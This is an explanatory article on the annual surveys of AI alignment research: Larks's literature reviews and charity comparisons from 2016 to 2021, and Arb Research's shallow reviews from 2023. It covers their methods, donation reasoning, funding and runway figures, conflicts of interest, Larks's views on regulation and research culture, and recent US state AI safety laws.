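# Annual surveys of AI alignment research: Larks's literature reviews and the shallow reviews

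## What the surveys are and who uses them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the field grew up outside universities, and its results are scattered across academic preprints, company reports, and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many of the researchers argue with one another. Since 2016, a handful of people have tried, about once a year, to list and describe all current work in the field in a single document, called a field survey.

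The two main series are the Larks reviews and the shallow reviews. The pseudonymous author Larks wrote six long posts from 2016 to 2021, which went through each year's papers and compared the organisations behind them so that donors could choose where to give. Gavin Leech has published the shallow reviews since 2023 with a co-author who posts as Stag and a changing group of colleagues. These reviews list lines of research and do not rank charities. They are called "shallow" as a warning to readers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* explains that its authors are specialists in almost none of the material and spent only about two hours on each entry.

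*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (Gavin Leech and Stag, 2023) argues that improving how a field allocates its people and money requires knowing how it allocates them now, and that alignment had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why". Projects stop without an announcement or carry on under another name. When Leech entered the field about five years earlier, people still called it "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. By 2023, the active lines of work had changed completely.

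The 2025 edition includes information that a reader would otherwise have to piece together. Arb Research found that a large share of OpenAI's public safety work now sits inside system cards, the 60-page documents it releases with its models. OpenAI had also named no successor to Superalignment, the team it set up in 2023 to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The edition's "graveyard" of inactive work included about half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Donors and newcomers choosing a topic would want to know all this before writing to anyone.

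### Some terms

The shallow reviews cover only technical AI safety, which is research on AI systems themselves that aims to stop them from causing large unintended harm. They exclude law and policy work. Larks also read papers on policy and strategy.

Larks's reviews group research by organisation, while the shallow reviews group it by research agenda. An agenda is a line of work that spans several papers, and often several organisations, with a shared method, aim or group of people. Arb Research use the term for work as different as Anthropic's research on circuits, a coherent programme that traces computations inside neural networks, and "iterative alignment", the leaderless everyday work of adjusting models' outputs at most AI companies.

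Many entries in a shallow review include a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the work is supposed to reduce risk. For "unlearning", the theory is roughly that a model picks up dangerous knowledge in training, say about viruses, and researchers then erase that knowledge to make the model safer to release. Erasing it from the finished model costs much less than training a new one. Entries also give estimates of how many people work on the agenda, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people count as one.

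Runway is how long an organisation could operate on the money it already has. Larks estimates it as cash plus pledged grants, divided by next year's budget. GovAI, a group in Oxford that studies the governance of AI, had about $3.5 million in cash at the end of 2021 and expected it to last two to three years. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants to individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety, so donors can give to it instead of choosing an organisation themselves.

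### The nine editions

Larks has a professional background in institutional investment, and the design of the reviews reflects it. In the *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared the job to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst. The titles changed as the field's name did. The first edition had "AI risk" in its title, and the second was the *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. The third was the *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, and all later editions, including the *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, kept "alignment" in the title.

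Leech, who posts on LessWrong as technicalities, co-founded Arb Research, the research consultancy that produces the shallow reviews. The first review had two named authors, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had five. Funding has been modest where a figure is public. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $5,000 for an update of the 2023 edition. It funded the 2025 edition under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

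| Edition | Authors | Published | Period covered | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | December 2016 | 2016, plus December 2015 | Donors already set on AI risk |
| *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | December 2017 | 2017 | Donors |
| *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | December 2018 | 2018 | Donors |
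| *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | December 2019 | 2019 | Donors |
| *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | 21 December 2020 | 2020 | Donors |
| *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | 23 December 2021 | 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021 | Donors |
| *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* | Leech, Stag | 27 November 2023 | Work active in 2023 | People looking up who works on what |
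| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Leech, Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordine, David Mathers | 29 December 2024 | 2024 | People looking up current work; new researchers |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Leech, Tomáš Gavenčiak and others at Arb Research | December 2025 | 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 | People looking up current work; new researchers |

Neither series covers most of what alignment researchers published in 2022, because Larks's last edition stops at the end of November 2021 and the first shallow review mostly lists outputs from 2023, with a few older ones that its authors thought to include.

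### The 2022 gap

On 30 August 2022, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that there would be no review that year, citing lack of time, conflicts of interest and the arrival of large funders. Larks made this public in case somebody else wanted to take over, but nobody continued the series in its old form. That same month, Thomas and Eli (2022) published a different kind of overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They listed the Larks reviews among earlier overviews but still thought there was no good source on who was doing what in technical alignment, and why.

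The document took about 75 hours. Thomas wrote roughly 85% of it and did most of the work during a summer training programme for alignment researchers. It opens with a table of 24 organisations, academics and projects, giving the problem each works on, its approach and its size. They range from one person's summer project to DeepMind, with more than 1,000 staff, about 20 to 25 of them on its alignment teams. The document differs from both annual series in its opinions, which Thomas and Eli sign separately and sometimes disagree on. For example, Thomas had mixed feelings about the startup Conjecture's study of how to do alignment research. Eli liked it somewhat more, probably because Eli expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive, leaving more time for indirect work to produce results.

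They expected mistakes and hoped readers would correct them, and readers did so at least twice. Thomas rewrote the entry on the Center for AI Safety after an employee commented, and added to the entry on the Center on Long-Term Risk after Jesse Clifton commented. The survey is a useful picture of the field in mid-2022, though neither author knew much of the academic work and they included only a few academics. There was no second edition under that title.

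### How they differ from expert consensus documents

Governments and large groups of scientists have also begun to publish their own overviews. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the closest in subject, and sets out the research that its contributors agree is most urgent. Casper, Mindermann and a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a meeting in May 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is another such overview, written with technical advice from a panel whose members were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

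Unlearning, which both kinds of document cover, shows the difference. Casper and Mindermann say researchers should prioritize methods that reliably remove dangerous capabilities from openly released models, and tests of whether someone could easily train those capabilities back in. Arb Research name 16 people who work on unlearning, estimate the total at 10 to 50 FTEs, list the funders, link 18 outputs and cite one critique, a paper arguing that existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. A grantmaker would use the first document to justify funding work on unlearning and the second to find a recipient.

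A small team can also be blunter. Arb Research wrote that Chinese AI companies "often don't attempt to be safe". Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and they probably would not have signed that sentence. But a shallow review has less authority because only its authors endorse it. The two groups do overlap. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Consensus, is one of the 16 names listed under unlearning, and Arb Research thanked him for help with the 2025 edition.

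### Who actually uses them

Although the Larks reviews had the narrower purpose, their effect is mostly no easier to find. Some years later, Larks was asked whether donors had benefited from the reviews or made specific decisions because of them. Larks answered that some had said so, sometimes years after the event, but generally without giving figures. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Larks heard of it only long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

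The clearest link between a review and a donation is Larks's own giving, and the other evidence is weaker. One reader of the 2016 edition, who had been debating the same choice between charities, called it enormously helpful but did not mention where the money went. Giving Compass, a website for donors, republished part of Larks's conclusions from one edition, so they appeared outside the forums. One of the people behind the LTFF responded to a review with updated figures on where its grants had gone, so at least some professional grantmakers were reading closely. None of these three examples identifies a gift that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

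By 2022 some readers thought small donors were the wrong place to look for the reviews' impact. Replying to Larks's notice, Nuño Sempere argued that the case for impact now rested on large funders reading the review and changing their minds. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be worth more than ever because so many more decisions were being made. Both later helped with the 2025 shallow review, Sempere with advice and Gooen with its website. Their argument is plausible, but it is about what could happen. The $5,000 from Open Philanthropy is firmer evidence, but only that a large funder wanted an updated list to exist. There is no public record of whether its staff then chose grants differently. Someone at Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, also offered to pay Larks for reviews of 2022 and 2023. The list of Larks's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the reviews also appeared,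 runs to January 2025 and includes no further review.

The evidence that newcomers, the intended audience, find the surveys useful is mostly expressions of thanks. One reader of the 2025 shallow review commented that each edition helped them understand the layout of the field a bit better. The "TT Self Study Journal", a public study diary on LessWrong, linked to the 2025 review in two entries in February 2026. But no newcomer seems to have written publicly that they chose what to work on because of one of these surveys.

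The surveys have a clearer use as source material for other writing. A blog post on stagnating donations to MIRI, a Berkeley institute that does mathematical alignment research, linked to the first Larks review to show how much money was going to other organisations. One post that links to the 2025 shallow review, from March 2026, is about which types of alignment research would probably benefit every sentient being. Work on that question has to start from a list of the types, which would take weeks to make from scratch. A January 2026 post on a training experiment and an April 2026 post on alternative methods of forecasting AI also link to the review, though a link alone may be only a pointer for the reader.

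Popularity is a poor substitute for this missing evidence. Technicalities' author page listed the 2023 shallow review with 348 points and 73 comments on LessWrong, which is a lot. But Larks complained that although the reviews earned plenty of votes, so did posts that took far less effort. Scores on the Effective Altruism Forum support his complaint. The 2020 review, a 68-minute read, had 155 points there, while a bare link Larks posted to the news of Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI had 133. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, rates the 2024 shallow review three out of five for credibility, but the review simply inherits the site's score for LessWrong as a venue.

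The public record of use would be somewhat thin even for a useful survey, because a researcher who searches the page for a half-remembered paper and finds it leaves no trace. Leech and Stag had this kind of use in mind when they made their first edition "unreadably long" so that people could search it. We can't tell from the record whether many people use the surveys this way or very few use them at all.

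No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by 6 December 2026, but one may still be coming, since the 2024 edition came out on 29 December and the 2025 edition also came out in December. The format may change. Arb Research estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year, and expect that it will eventually stop being sensible to make such a detailed list by hand, even with help from language models. When a reader offered to help think about future presentations, one of the team replied that they were considering a "real-time rather than annual" version and would talk about it later.

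## How Larks compared organisations and chose where to donate

The aim of the Larks reviews hardly changed in six years. Larks judged what each organisation had produced over the past twelve months, compared that with what it had spent, and used the result to decide where to give. Larks admitted in the first edition that the comparison would take a lot of judgement, because nobody can measure how far a paper lowers the risk from AI. GiveWell, by contrast, can compare health charities by the years of life a donation adds, and a securities analyst can compare companies by their profits.

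That makes the analyst the closer of the two comparisons. An analyst reads what a company publishes, questions its managers and tries to reach a view that no single document contains. Some of Larks's advice to charities also follows stock market practice. In 2016 Larks asked every organisation to publish a short document each December, giving its goals, how well it had met the previous year's goals, and three years of income and spending. Larks also suggested that senior staff hold question sessions when visiting cities with many donors, a cheap version of the tours on which company managers meet investors.

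### From papers to a comparison

Larks first collected the year's papers and sorted them by organisation. A joint paper went under its first author's organisation, with a note naming the others. Larks then wrote a paragraph on most of the papers, summarising the argument and giving an opinion of it.

Larks's 2021 comments on an essay by Andrew Critch explain the economic reasoning clearly enough for donors to see exactly where they disagree. Critch had described futures in which individual AI systems are well aligned, but competition between companies forces them to sacrifice that alignment until humanity dies out. Larks found the models a bit confusing and replied with textbook economics. Competition fierce enough to make every firm maximally efficient is normally very good for customers, and a firm in such a market could not afford fortified compounds or a fight with humanity. Larks then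 tried to rescue the argument by supposing that the firms take advantage of weak property rights, but remarked that the way to align AI would then be to tax carbon.

Larks asked what each paper added and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Work that also made AI more capable counted for less. Larks ranked technical results above essays on strategy, partly because later researchers can build on a theorem, but pointed out that non-experts find the essays much easier to judge. Larks generally had not checked the proofs, and wrote of one paper in the 2017 edition that it seemed impressive "but I didn't really understand it". The verdicts on technical work are therefore probably less reliable than those on strategy essays.

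From 2019, each paper also had a topic tag, which let readers search by subject in a document sorted by organisation. Larks chose the tags informally, so the 2021 list of 21 includes both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm".

Larks got much of the financial information by emailing organisations, and in later years also asked who had joined or left. Organisations were far more willing to mention arrivals than departures. Larks then sent them drafts to check, reaching six organisations in 2016 and at least 22 in 2021. This presumably caught errors, but relying on cooperation also gave the organisations some influence over the result. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group, asked Larks to leave it out of the analysis. Larks agreed, which a securities analyst would not do for a company, but remarked that FHI would have been a strong candidate for a donation.

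The first edition has the clearest example of the final step, comparing output with spending. Larks listed five pieces of work as the most valuable of 2016. One of them, a list of open research problems called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from none of the charities. MIRI produced two and contributed to a third. FHI worked with DeepMind on the fifth, about AI systems that people can safely interrupt. MIRI spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million. By that count MIRI did better for its money, but Larks was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful. In MIRI's favour, Larks believed that nobody else would do its research if it stopped. Larks decided to give to both, with somewhat more to MIRI. The comparison of output with spending had little influence on this decision, and a different view of how replaceable MIRI was could have led Larks to give more to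 FHI.

### How urgent is the appeal?

An organisation can produce a lot per dollar and still have no use for more money, so Larks also estimated each one's runway by dividing its reserves by the next year's budget. At the end of 2021, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, had $6.6 million and planned to spend $3.6 million in 2022, a runway of 1.8 years. AI Safety Support, which coached people trying to enter the field, had $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, a runway of 0.7 years.

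Larks discounted appeals from charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves (in 2018 the limit was a year). A charity that has a year's money before its December fundraising will have more than that afterwards, and can ask again the following winter. Larks also thought large reserves free a charity from having to convince donors of its value. By this rule, a donor should slightly discount an appeal from 80,000 Hours, which had 22 months of reserves, and treat one from AI Safety Support as urgent.

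Larks called this "a very naïve calculation" and told readers to treat the results as suggestive only. The table's last column shows one reason by recalculating runway on the assumption that each organisation kept spending at its 2021 rate.

| Organisation | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Larks's runway | Runway at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $3,032,000 | $3,600,000 | $6,600,000 | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
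| AI Safety Camp (research camps for newcomers) | $29,665 | $153,400 | $236,000 | 1.5 years | 8.0 years |
| BERI (support for university research groups) | $2,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,400,000 | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (runs LessWrong) | $1,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,900,000 | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| AI Safety Support | $170,000 | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |

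AI Safety Support looks short of money mainly because it planned to grow almost fourfold. A charity can shorten its runway, and so seem to need money more urgently, just by setting a larger budget. The formula also ignores restrictions on how a charity may use its money. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, had about $5.5 million in cash and pledges but estimated its runway at around 16 months, because it could not use restricted funds to run its operations.

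Larks did not decide on runway alone either. In 2019 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, had 2.2 years of runway, well over the limit. Larks thought this made a donation less urgent but planned one anyway, because donors had so few ways to fund technical safety research directly.

### Past output or personal judgement

Larks thought many funders followed a "Great Man theory" of investment, in which they find someone very clever who understands the problem and back that person. Larks saw merit in this but worried that it over-funds good talkers and the donor's own friends, because inside information "invariably favours those you are close to socially". Readers can check a judgement that rests on published papers. Comparing organisations also kept them accountable, and small donors could not easily pay individual researchers anyway. Larks attributed the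 preference for results partly to a background in institutional investment. The drawback of relying on published work was that a lot of discussion had moved into private documents that Larks could not read.

This method puts new groups at a disadvantage. Larks accepted that and compared them to startups, which raise their first money from people who know the founders and turn to the public once they have a record. CHAI's history fits the comparison. It opened in August 2016 with more than $5 million, and Larks declined to judge it before it had published anything. In 2017 it was not looking for money. Larks first reviewed it in detail in 2018 and decided to donate.

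The wait did CHAI no harm because it was already well funded. A new group without wealthy supporters would have a harder time. Larks argued in 2016 that if a group's initial funding was too little to produce a track record, more would be unlikely to help. That is hard to believe of a group that needs six more months to finish a paper. Leaving young groups to be funded by people who know them also brings back the social bias that Larks wanted to avoid, at an earlier stage.

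Other work produced no papers for Larks to judge. Larks had donated to CFAR, which runs rationality workshops, but did not know how to evaluate it and in 2016 chose "to say nothing rather than do a bad job". The 2021 entry for Convergence, a small strategy group, lists no relevant public research, although the group had advised an investment firm that year and evaluated four AI companies for it. Larks was also wary of giving credit for workshops, reasoning that good ones should lead to papers. After MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private, Larks had almost nothing from it to assess.

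Differences in size also made organisations harder to compare, because Larks could cover everything from one that published a single report but only a sample of CHAI's output. Larks warned that this understated CHAI's output more than any other organisation's. Any comparison of output per dollar would therefore tend to favour small groups.

The method also measures the average value of the money an organisation has already spent, when a donor needs to know what the next donation would buy. Larks acknowledged this in the first edition and promised to adjust for it. Open Philanthropy had addressed the problem more directly in its own review of MIRI by concentrating on papers by recent employees, since new money would pay for more people like them. Larks disagreed with this approach because productive new hires can hide a decline among the founders, much as a company can buy growth to cover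 weakness in its main business. That is a good reason to look at the whole organisation, but doing so does not tell a donor what the next researcher would produce. In practice Larks handled the problem case by case. In 2018, for example, Larks counted it against FHI that it needed the money for a researcher's entire contract up front, which raised the effective cost of funding work there.

### Where Larks gave

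Every edition ends with Larks's own donation decision, written in rot13 so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Rot13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so LTFF becomes YGSS. The decoded passages describe where Larks planned to donate, without amounts or confirmation that the donations were made.

| Edition | Planned donations | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
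| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute (GCRI) | MIRI's work was hard to replace; FHI's was more directly relevant |
| 2017 | Significant gifts to MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller one to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive | Nobody else would do MIRI's work; GCRI produced a lot on about $117,000 a year |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI; also individual researchers, paid after doing useful work | CHAI's quality and volume; GCRI's low costs |
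| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, the LTFF and Ought, a non-profit research lab | CHAI and Ought were rare chances to fund technical work; the LTFF reached small projects |
| 2020 | A significant gift to CHAI; the LTFF; probably BERI | CHAI could most credibly use more money; BERI could strengthen academic research |
| 2021 | The LTFF, with BERI as the probable second pick | The LTFF's support for individual researchers |

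Larks's break with MIRI is the strongest evidence that Larks took the method seriously. Larks had been a summer fellow there, had friends on the staff and had donated for many years. In 2018 Larks wrote that donating again would not be in good faith because MIRI disclosed so little, and repeated this in 2019. By 2020 Larks was objecting that MIRI, a large organisation, had gone years without tangible evidence of its work.

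Larks applied the rule less strictly in other cases. In 2017 MIRI cited a series of online posts as a major achievement, but Larks refused to count them until someone wrote them up as papers. Larks thought that on published papers alone it looked like "something of a 'down year'" for MIRI, but still gave it a significant donation. GCRI's output fell in 2019, when it had meant to expand. Larks still planned to donate to it, in case the timing was just unlucky, but did not name GCRI in the next year's decision.

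In 2018, Larks planned to pay individual researchers who had already produced something good, without requiring them to apply. This plan departed from the preference for organisations, but it followed the principle of paying for past output most closely.

Over the six years, Larks shifted from donating to research groups to donating through an intermediary, the LTFF. Larks had been sceptical of the fund when it made few, cautious grants and had a single manager who already had access to much more money at Open Philanthropy. By 2019 it had four managers and was funding small projects that ordinary donors could not reach. Larks calculated that the fund granted about $4.96 million in 2021, roughly two thirds of it for work relevant to AI. Larks would have made 85% of the grants by value.

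In the same review, Larks strongly criticised the LTFF's lack of openness. In December 2021 the total on its website was about eight months out of date and missed 55 grants worth around $3.5 million. Larks gave anyway because the fund had privately shared enough information, which is hard to reconcile with the case for public evidence. The LTFF had shown Larks its recent grants, while MIRI had not let Larks see its secret research, but an ordinary reader could not check either of them. One reader also asked which research organisation Larks would have picked if funds and support groups like BERI were not an option, since large funders, including the LTFF, could use the answer. The complaint is fair, because Larks compared research groups at length and then gave to a fund that makes its own comparisons.

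### The 2021 poll and the conflicts of interest

In 2021 Larks tried a new source of evidence, asking each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded. The LTFF was the clear winner, and a general wish to "fund something that seems underfunded" came a distant second. Larks counted the result as a significant point in the LTFF's favour, since the respondents knew the research and the researchers far better than an outsider could.

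Larks listed several possible biases in the poll. Organisations are more likely to name a group that is well known and socially central. Some refused to answer, and those on better terms with Larks were probably more willing. Some may also have hoped for LTFF grants, though Larks thought each could expect only a small share of any extra money. Larks published no counts, so readers cannot tell how many organisations answered or how large the lead was. The poll also measures reputation among insiders, which Larks had spent five years trying not to rely on.

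Conflicts of interest were a bigger problem for the 2021 edition. Larks had been strict about them from the beginning, and in 2016 criticised Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI because its staff had housing and dating ties to the people they were assessing. Larks's own early disclosures were detailed, and the 2017 one listed friends at MIRI, FHI, AI Impacts and other groups but none at GCRI, and told worried readers to give GCRI extra weight. In 2019 Larks did not evaluate the grants of Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, because of conflicts with both.

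By 2021 Larks had many conflicts of interest and could not disclose them all individually because of "another ethical constraint", which the review left unexplained. Larks asked readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. One commenter objected that such a broad warning was uninformative, and proposed labelling each conflict as mild or as moderate to strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had put something like it in an earlier draft, but the constraint made it difficult even to reveal which groups the conflicts involved. For this reason Larks would not call the gift to the LTFF a "recommendation" and said only that this was where the money was going. Readers can still check the summaries against the papers, but they have to either take the final choice on trust or ignore it.

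### Why the series stopped

Larks had always written the reviews around a full-time job. In 2017 Larks apologised for having much less time than the year before, and in 2018 blamed procrastination, a computer game and a new position at a hedge fund. The field kept growing, and in the 2021 edition Larks advertised for a research assistant to email organisations, search their websites and fill in a spreadsheet. Larks explained that gathering scattered information was taking up more of the time and leaving less for analysis.

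Small donors also had fewer meaningful choices. Larks wrote in 2021 that more and more of the best work was happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where donors "can't really do much". Many of the charities were also well funded. Open Philanthropy spent about $68.5 million on AI that year by Larks's estimate, including $12 million for CHAI. That was six times CHAI's entire spending in 2019, so a private gift to CHAI could make little difference.

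In August 2022 Larks gave three reasons for skipping that year's review: too little time, conflicts of interest and the arrival of large funders. All three were already visible in the last edition. Larks had expected one of the new funders, the FTX Foundation, to make "large and thoughtful grants". The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November 2022, but Larks did not resume the series.

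## Larks's views on policy, secrecy and research culture

Each Larks review includes opinions on how AI safety is likely to succeed and how researchers, donors and governments should behave. Larks reused much of the text from year to year and advised against reading the whole document from start to finish. But Larks uses these opinions to decide which papers earn credit when comparing organisations, so a donor who rejects them has reason to discount the rankings too.

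### The research flywheel

By 2018 Larks had a simple model of success called the "research flywheel". Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people who enjoy a puzzle or want to help. Solving some of these problems gives the field prestige and attracts more people, who find further problems. In 2021 Larks wrote that this should lead a growing share of AI researchers to care about safety and choose safer methods voluntarily, because workers, managers and specialist investors wanted them to. Politicians, governments and voters have no part in the model. Larks admitted that the model had weak spots, such as China.

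Under this model, a good technical result is valuable both as progress and as a way to recruit people to the field. Strategy papers are less valuable. Larks thought that many of them added little, and suspected that people already involved in technical work would write them anyway, but made an exception for essays about which technical approaches are more promising.

Larks was even warier of popular outreach. In 2017 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge was planning a publicity project, and Larks warned that popular efforts could damage the field's credibility with mainstream researchers. The project turned out to be a small one, a modification of the computer game Civilization V that added research into superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A year later Larks wrote that the media attention "seemed less bad than I expected". This is one of the few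 cases where Larks checked a worry about outreach against the result.

### Alex Flint's objection

The most detailed criticism of the flywheel is Alex Flint's *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*. Flint admired Larks for stating a theory of success clearly enough to criticise, but called the theory "completely wrong". Flint thought the field needed depth, meaning technical work that really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. In Flint's view, growth makes such work harder by default, much as adding employees to a company makes it harder for anyone to get important work done, because most people find it difficult to ignore the mess building up around them. Flint accepted that the field had to grow but wanted growth to be gradual and a by-product of depth.

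A commenter named Linda thought the comparison with a company was misleading. Someone at MIRI had told Linda that he hardly read other people's work, so extra papers would not distract him much. Linda blamed the pressure to publish instead. Flint then narrowed the claim, saying he was glad to help anyone who wanted to work on safety and objected only to using credibility and prestige to attract people. Flint argued that those rewards bring in people who don't care about the problem and tempt those who do to chase status. Linda replied that some well-motivated people will join only once the field is respectable.

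The narrower objection is persuasive, partly because Larks supplied evidence for it. Larks wrote that the field's growing respectability and funding had attracted many new researchers and, as a side effect, considerable low-quality work. But nobody in the exchange could measure depth. Flint asked which papers from 2012 or 2018 had really advanced the field and found the question very hard to answer, even with hindsight. Larks kept the flywheel in the 2021 edition.

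Flint broadly agreed with Larks about strategy and policy papers. Another commenter defended strategy research, arguing that it can give an overview that is hard to get while exploring. Flint replied that it was important but extremely difficult to do well, and named early essays by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as successes.

### The argument against pushing for regulation

In 2016, Larks described a change of mind about seeking government action on AI risk, writing, "I now think this is a mistake." AI risk looks like a textbook case for such action because a developer of dangerous AI endangers everybody else. Economists usually respond to such problems with taxes or legal liability, and the danger of irreversible harm might justify outright regulation. Larks gave roughly the following argument against government action in every edition.

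1. Governments make policy on technical subjects in consultation with outside experts and interest groups. Without agreement among the leading researchers in machine learning, they will not enact anything useful.
2. Campaigning for regulation before the experts agree makes agreement less likely. Researchers may see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of progress, like the opponents of genetically modified food, and the field could split into hostile camps as it did over climate change.
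3. Researchers who regard safety law as a burden to evade will be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily. The law itself may achieve nothing.

Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general population was probably harmful on balance. Nuclear power was the only field Larks could think of where scientists are fairly content with strict rules, which Larks attributed to the fact that many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists themselves. From 2020 on, Larks added that those rules had more or less ended progress in nuclear power and that this had greatly harmed the climate.

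The exception may fit AI better than the rule, because many of the people warning about AI are AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report. The argument also doesn't cover what to do if dangerous systems arrive before the experts agree. Larks did not dismiss all policy work, however, and in 2021 praised *Future Proof* as more realistic than many earlier policy papers. The report urged the British government to appoint a chief risk officer.

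### What happened after 2021

Three American states have since passed laws on the most advanced AI models, which gives the argument a partial test. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework.

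The companies at first behaved much as Larks would have predicted. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then announced their support a month after the governor signed it. New York passed the law against the wishes of companies that employ many of the leading experts, and their public opposition did not last. This counts somewhat against Larks, but a company's statements are weak evidence of what its researchers think, and a company may praise a law only because it can no longer stop it.

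Larks could also reply that these laws are not very useful. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's highest fine, for repeat violations, is $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which a company has to register. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but its effects will not be visible for some time. The laws also do not settle whether appeals to the general public do harm, since a legislature can act without a popular campaign.

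Larks's view of regulation has changed a great deal. In January 2025 Larks published *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan for developing superintelligence relatively safely. All the leading AI companies would train, evaluate and get approval for new models on the same schedule, with access to markets as the incentive to comply. The plan assumes that rushing to superintelligence would by default be catastrophic. It would give regulators far more power than the three state laws do, and it relies on governments, which the flywheel left out. Larks could still believe that campaigning to the public is the wrong way to get such rules.

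A commenter on *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* doubted that the schedule would hold, because a company about to pass a threshold would be tempted to use the new model internally without submitting it for approval. The commenter also expected a regulator with this much power to impose an unlimited pause, since any model close to superintelligence would be at least somewhat dangerous. This second worry resembles Larks's own complaint about nuclear power.

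### Near-term issues

Some people in the field hope to build support for work on extinction risk by connecting it to nearer-term AI problems, such as biased algorithms or lost jobs. Larks was sceptical, mainly because these worries seemed weak. In Larks's view, a self-driving car can cause only a local tragedy, and its maker has good reason to prevent one. Larks noted that new jobs have usually replaced old ones, and thought AI able to do every job would raise more serious concerns than unemployment. Larks considered algorithmic bias an essentially political issue, with some connection to the problem of teaching AI human values.

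Larks acknowledged that near-term work might introduce people to the larger risks, but thought this approach was somewhat disingenuous and likely to put off anyone who saw through the weaker arguments. One paper had already rejected the precautionary principle for AI after refuting bad arguments about unemployment. Larks also mentioned speculation that near-term ethics could work like greenwashing, by letting people respond to concerns about extinction by talking about their work on privacy.

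In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone made one of the better cases against this division. They argued that sorting AI issues into near-term and long-term hides other differences, such as how certain and how large a harm is, and that some issues fall in between, like the long-run effect of algorithmic discrimination on inequality. Larks answered that everyone would call that example short-term, and knew of no confusion that the new categories would clear up.

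A more practical reply is that institutions set up for near-term problems could later regulate more dangerous AI. Larks considered this in 2021 when discussing the European Union's proposed AI law, but doubted it because the EU often leaves flawed regulations unamended. The RAISE Act gives Larks some support, because it defines catastrophic risk partly as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, which shows that lawmakers were willing to address extreme harm directly. Earlier laws on privacy or bias may still have made that easier.

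### Secret research

Larks wanted researchers to be open about most safety work but saw no benefit in spreading the ability to build advanced AI. Some safety research also reveals how to make AI more capable, and Larks thought researchers should keep that work private. Donors who fund people who say their work is important but secret may be paying charlatans, but refusing to fund them encourages researchers to publish dangerous information to raise money.

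The dilemma became practical in 2018, when MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. Larks thought MIRI was in just the sort of situation where extreme secrecy might be necessary, but also suggested other reasons a group might publish nothing, including "we failed to produce anything publishable". Secrecy also makes it harder for the field to attract people, because hiding its best work makes it look unproductive.

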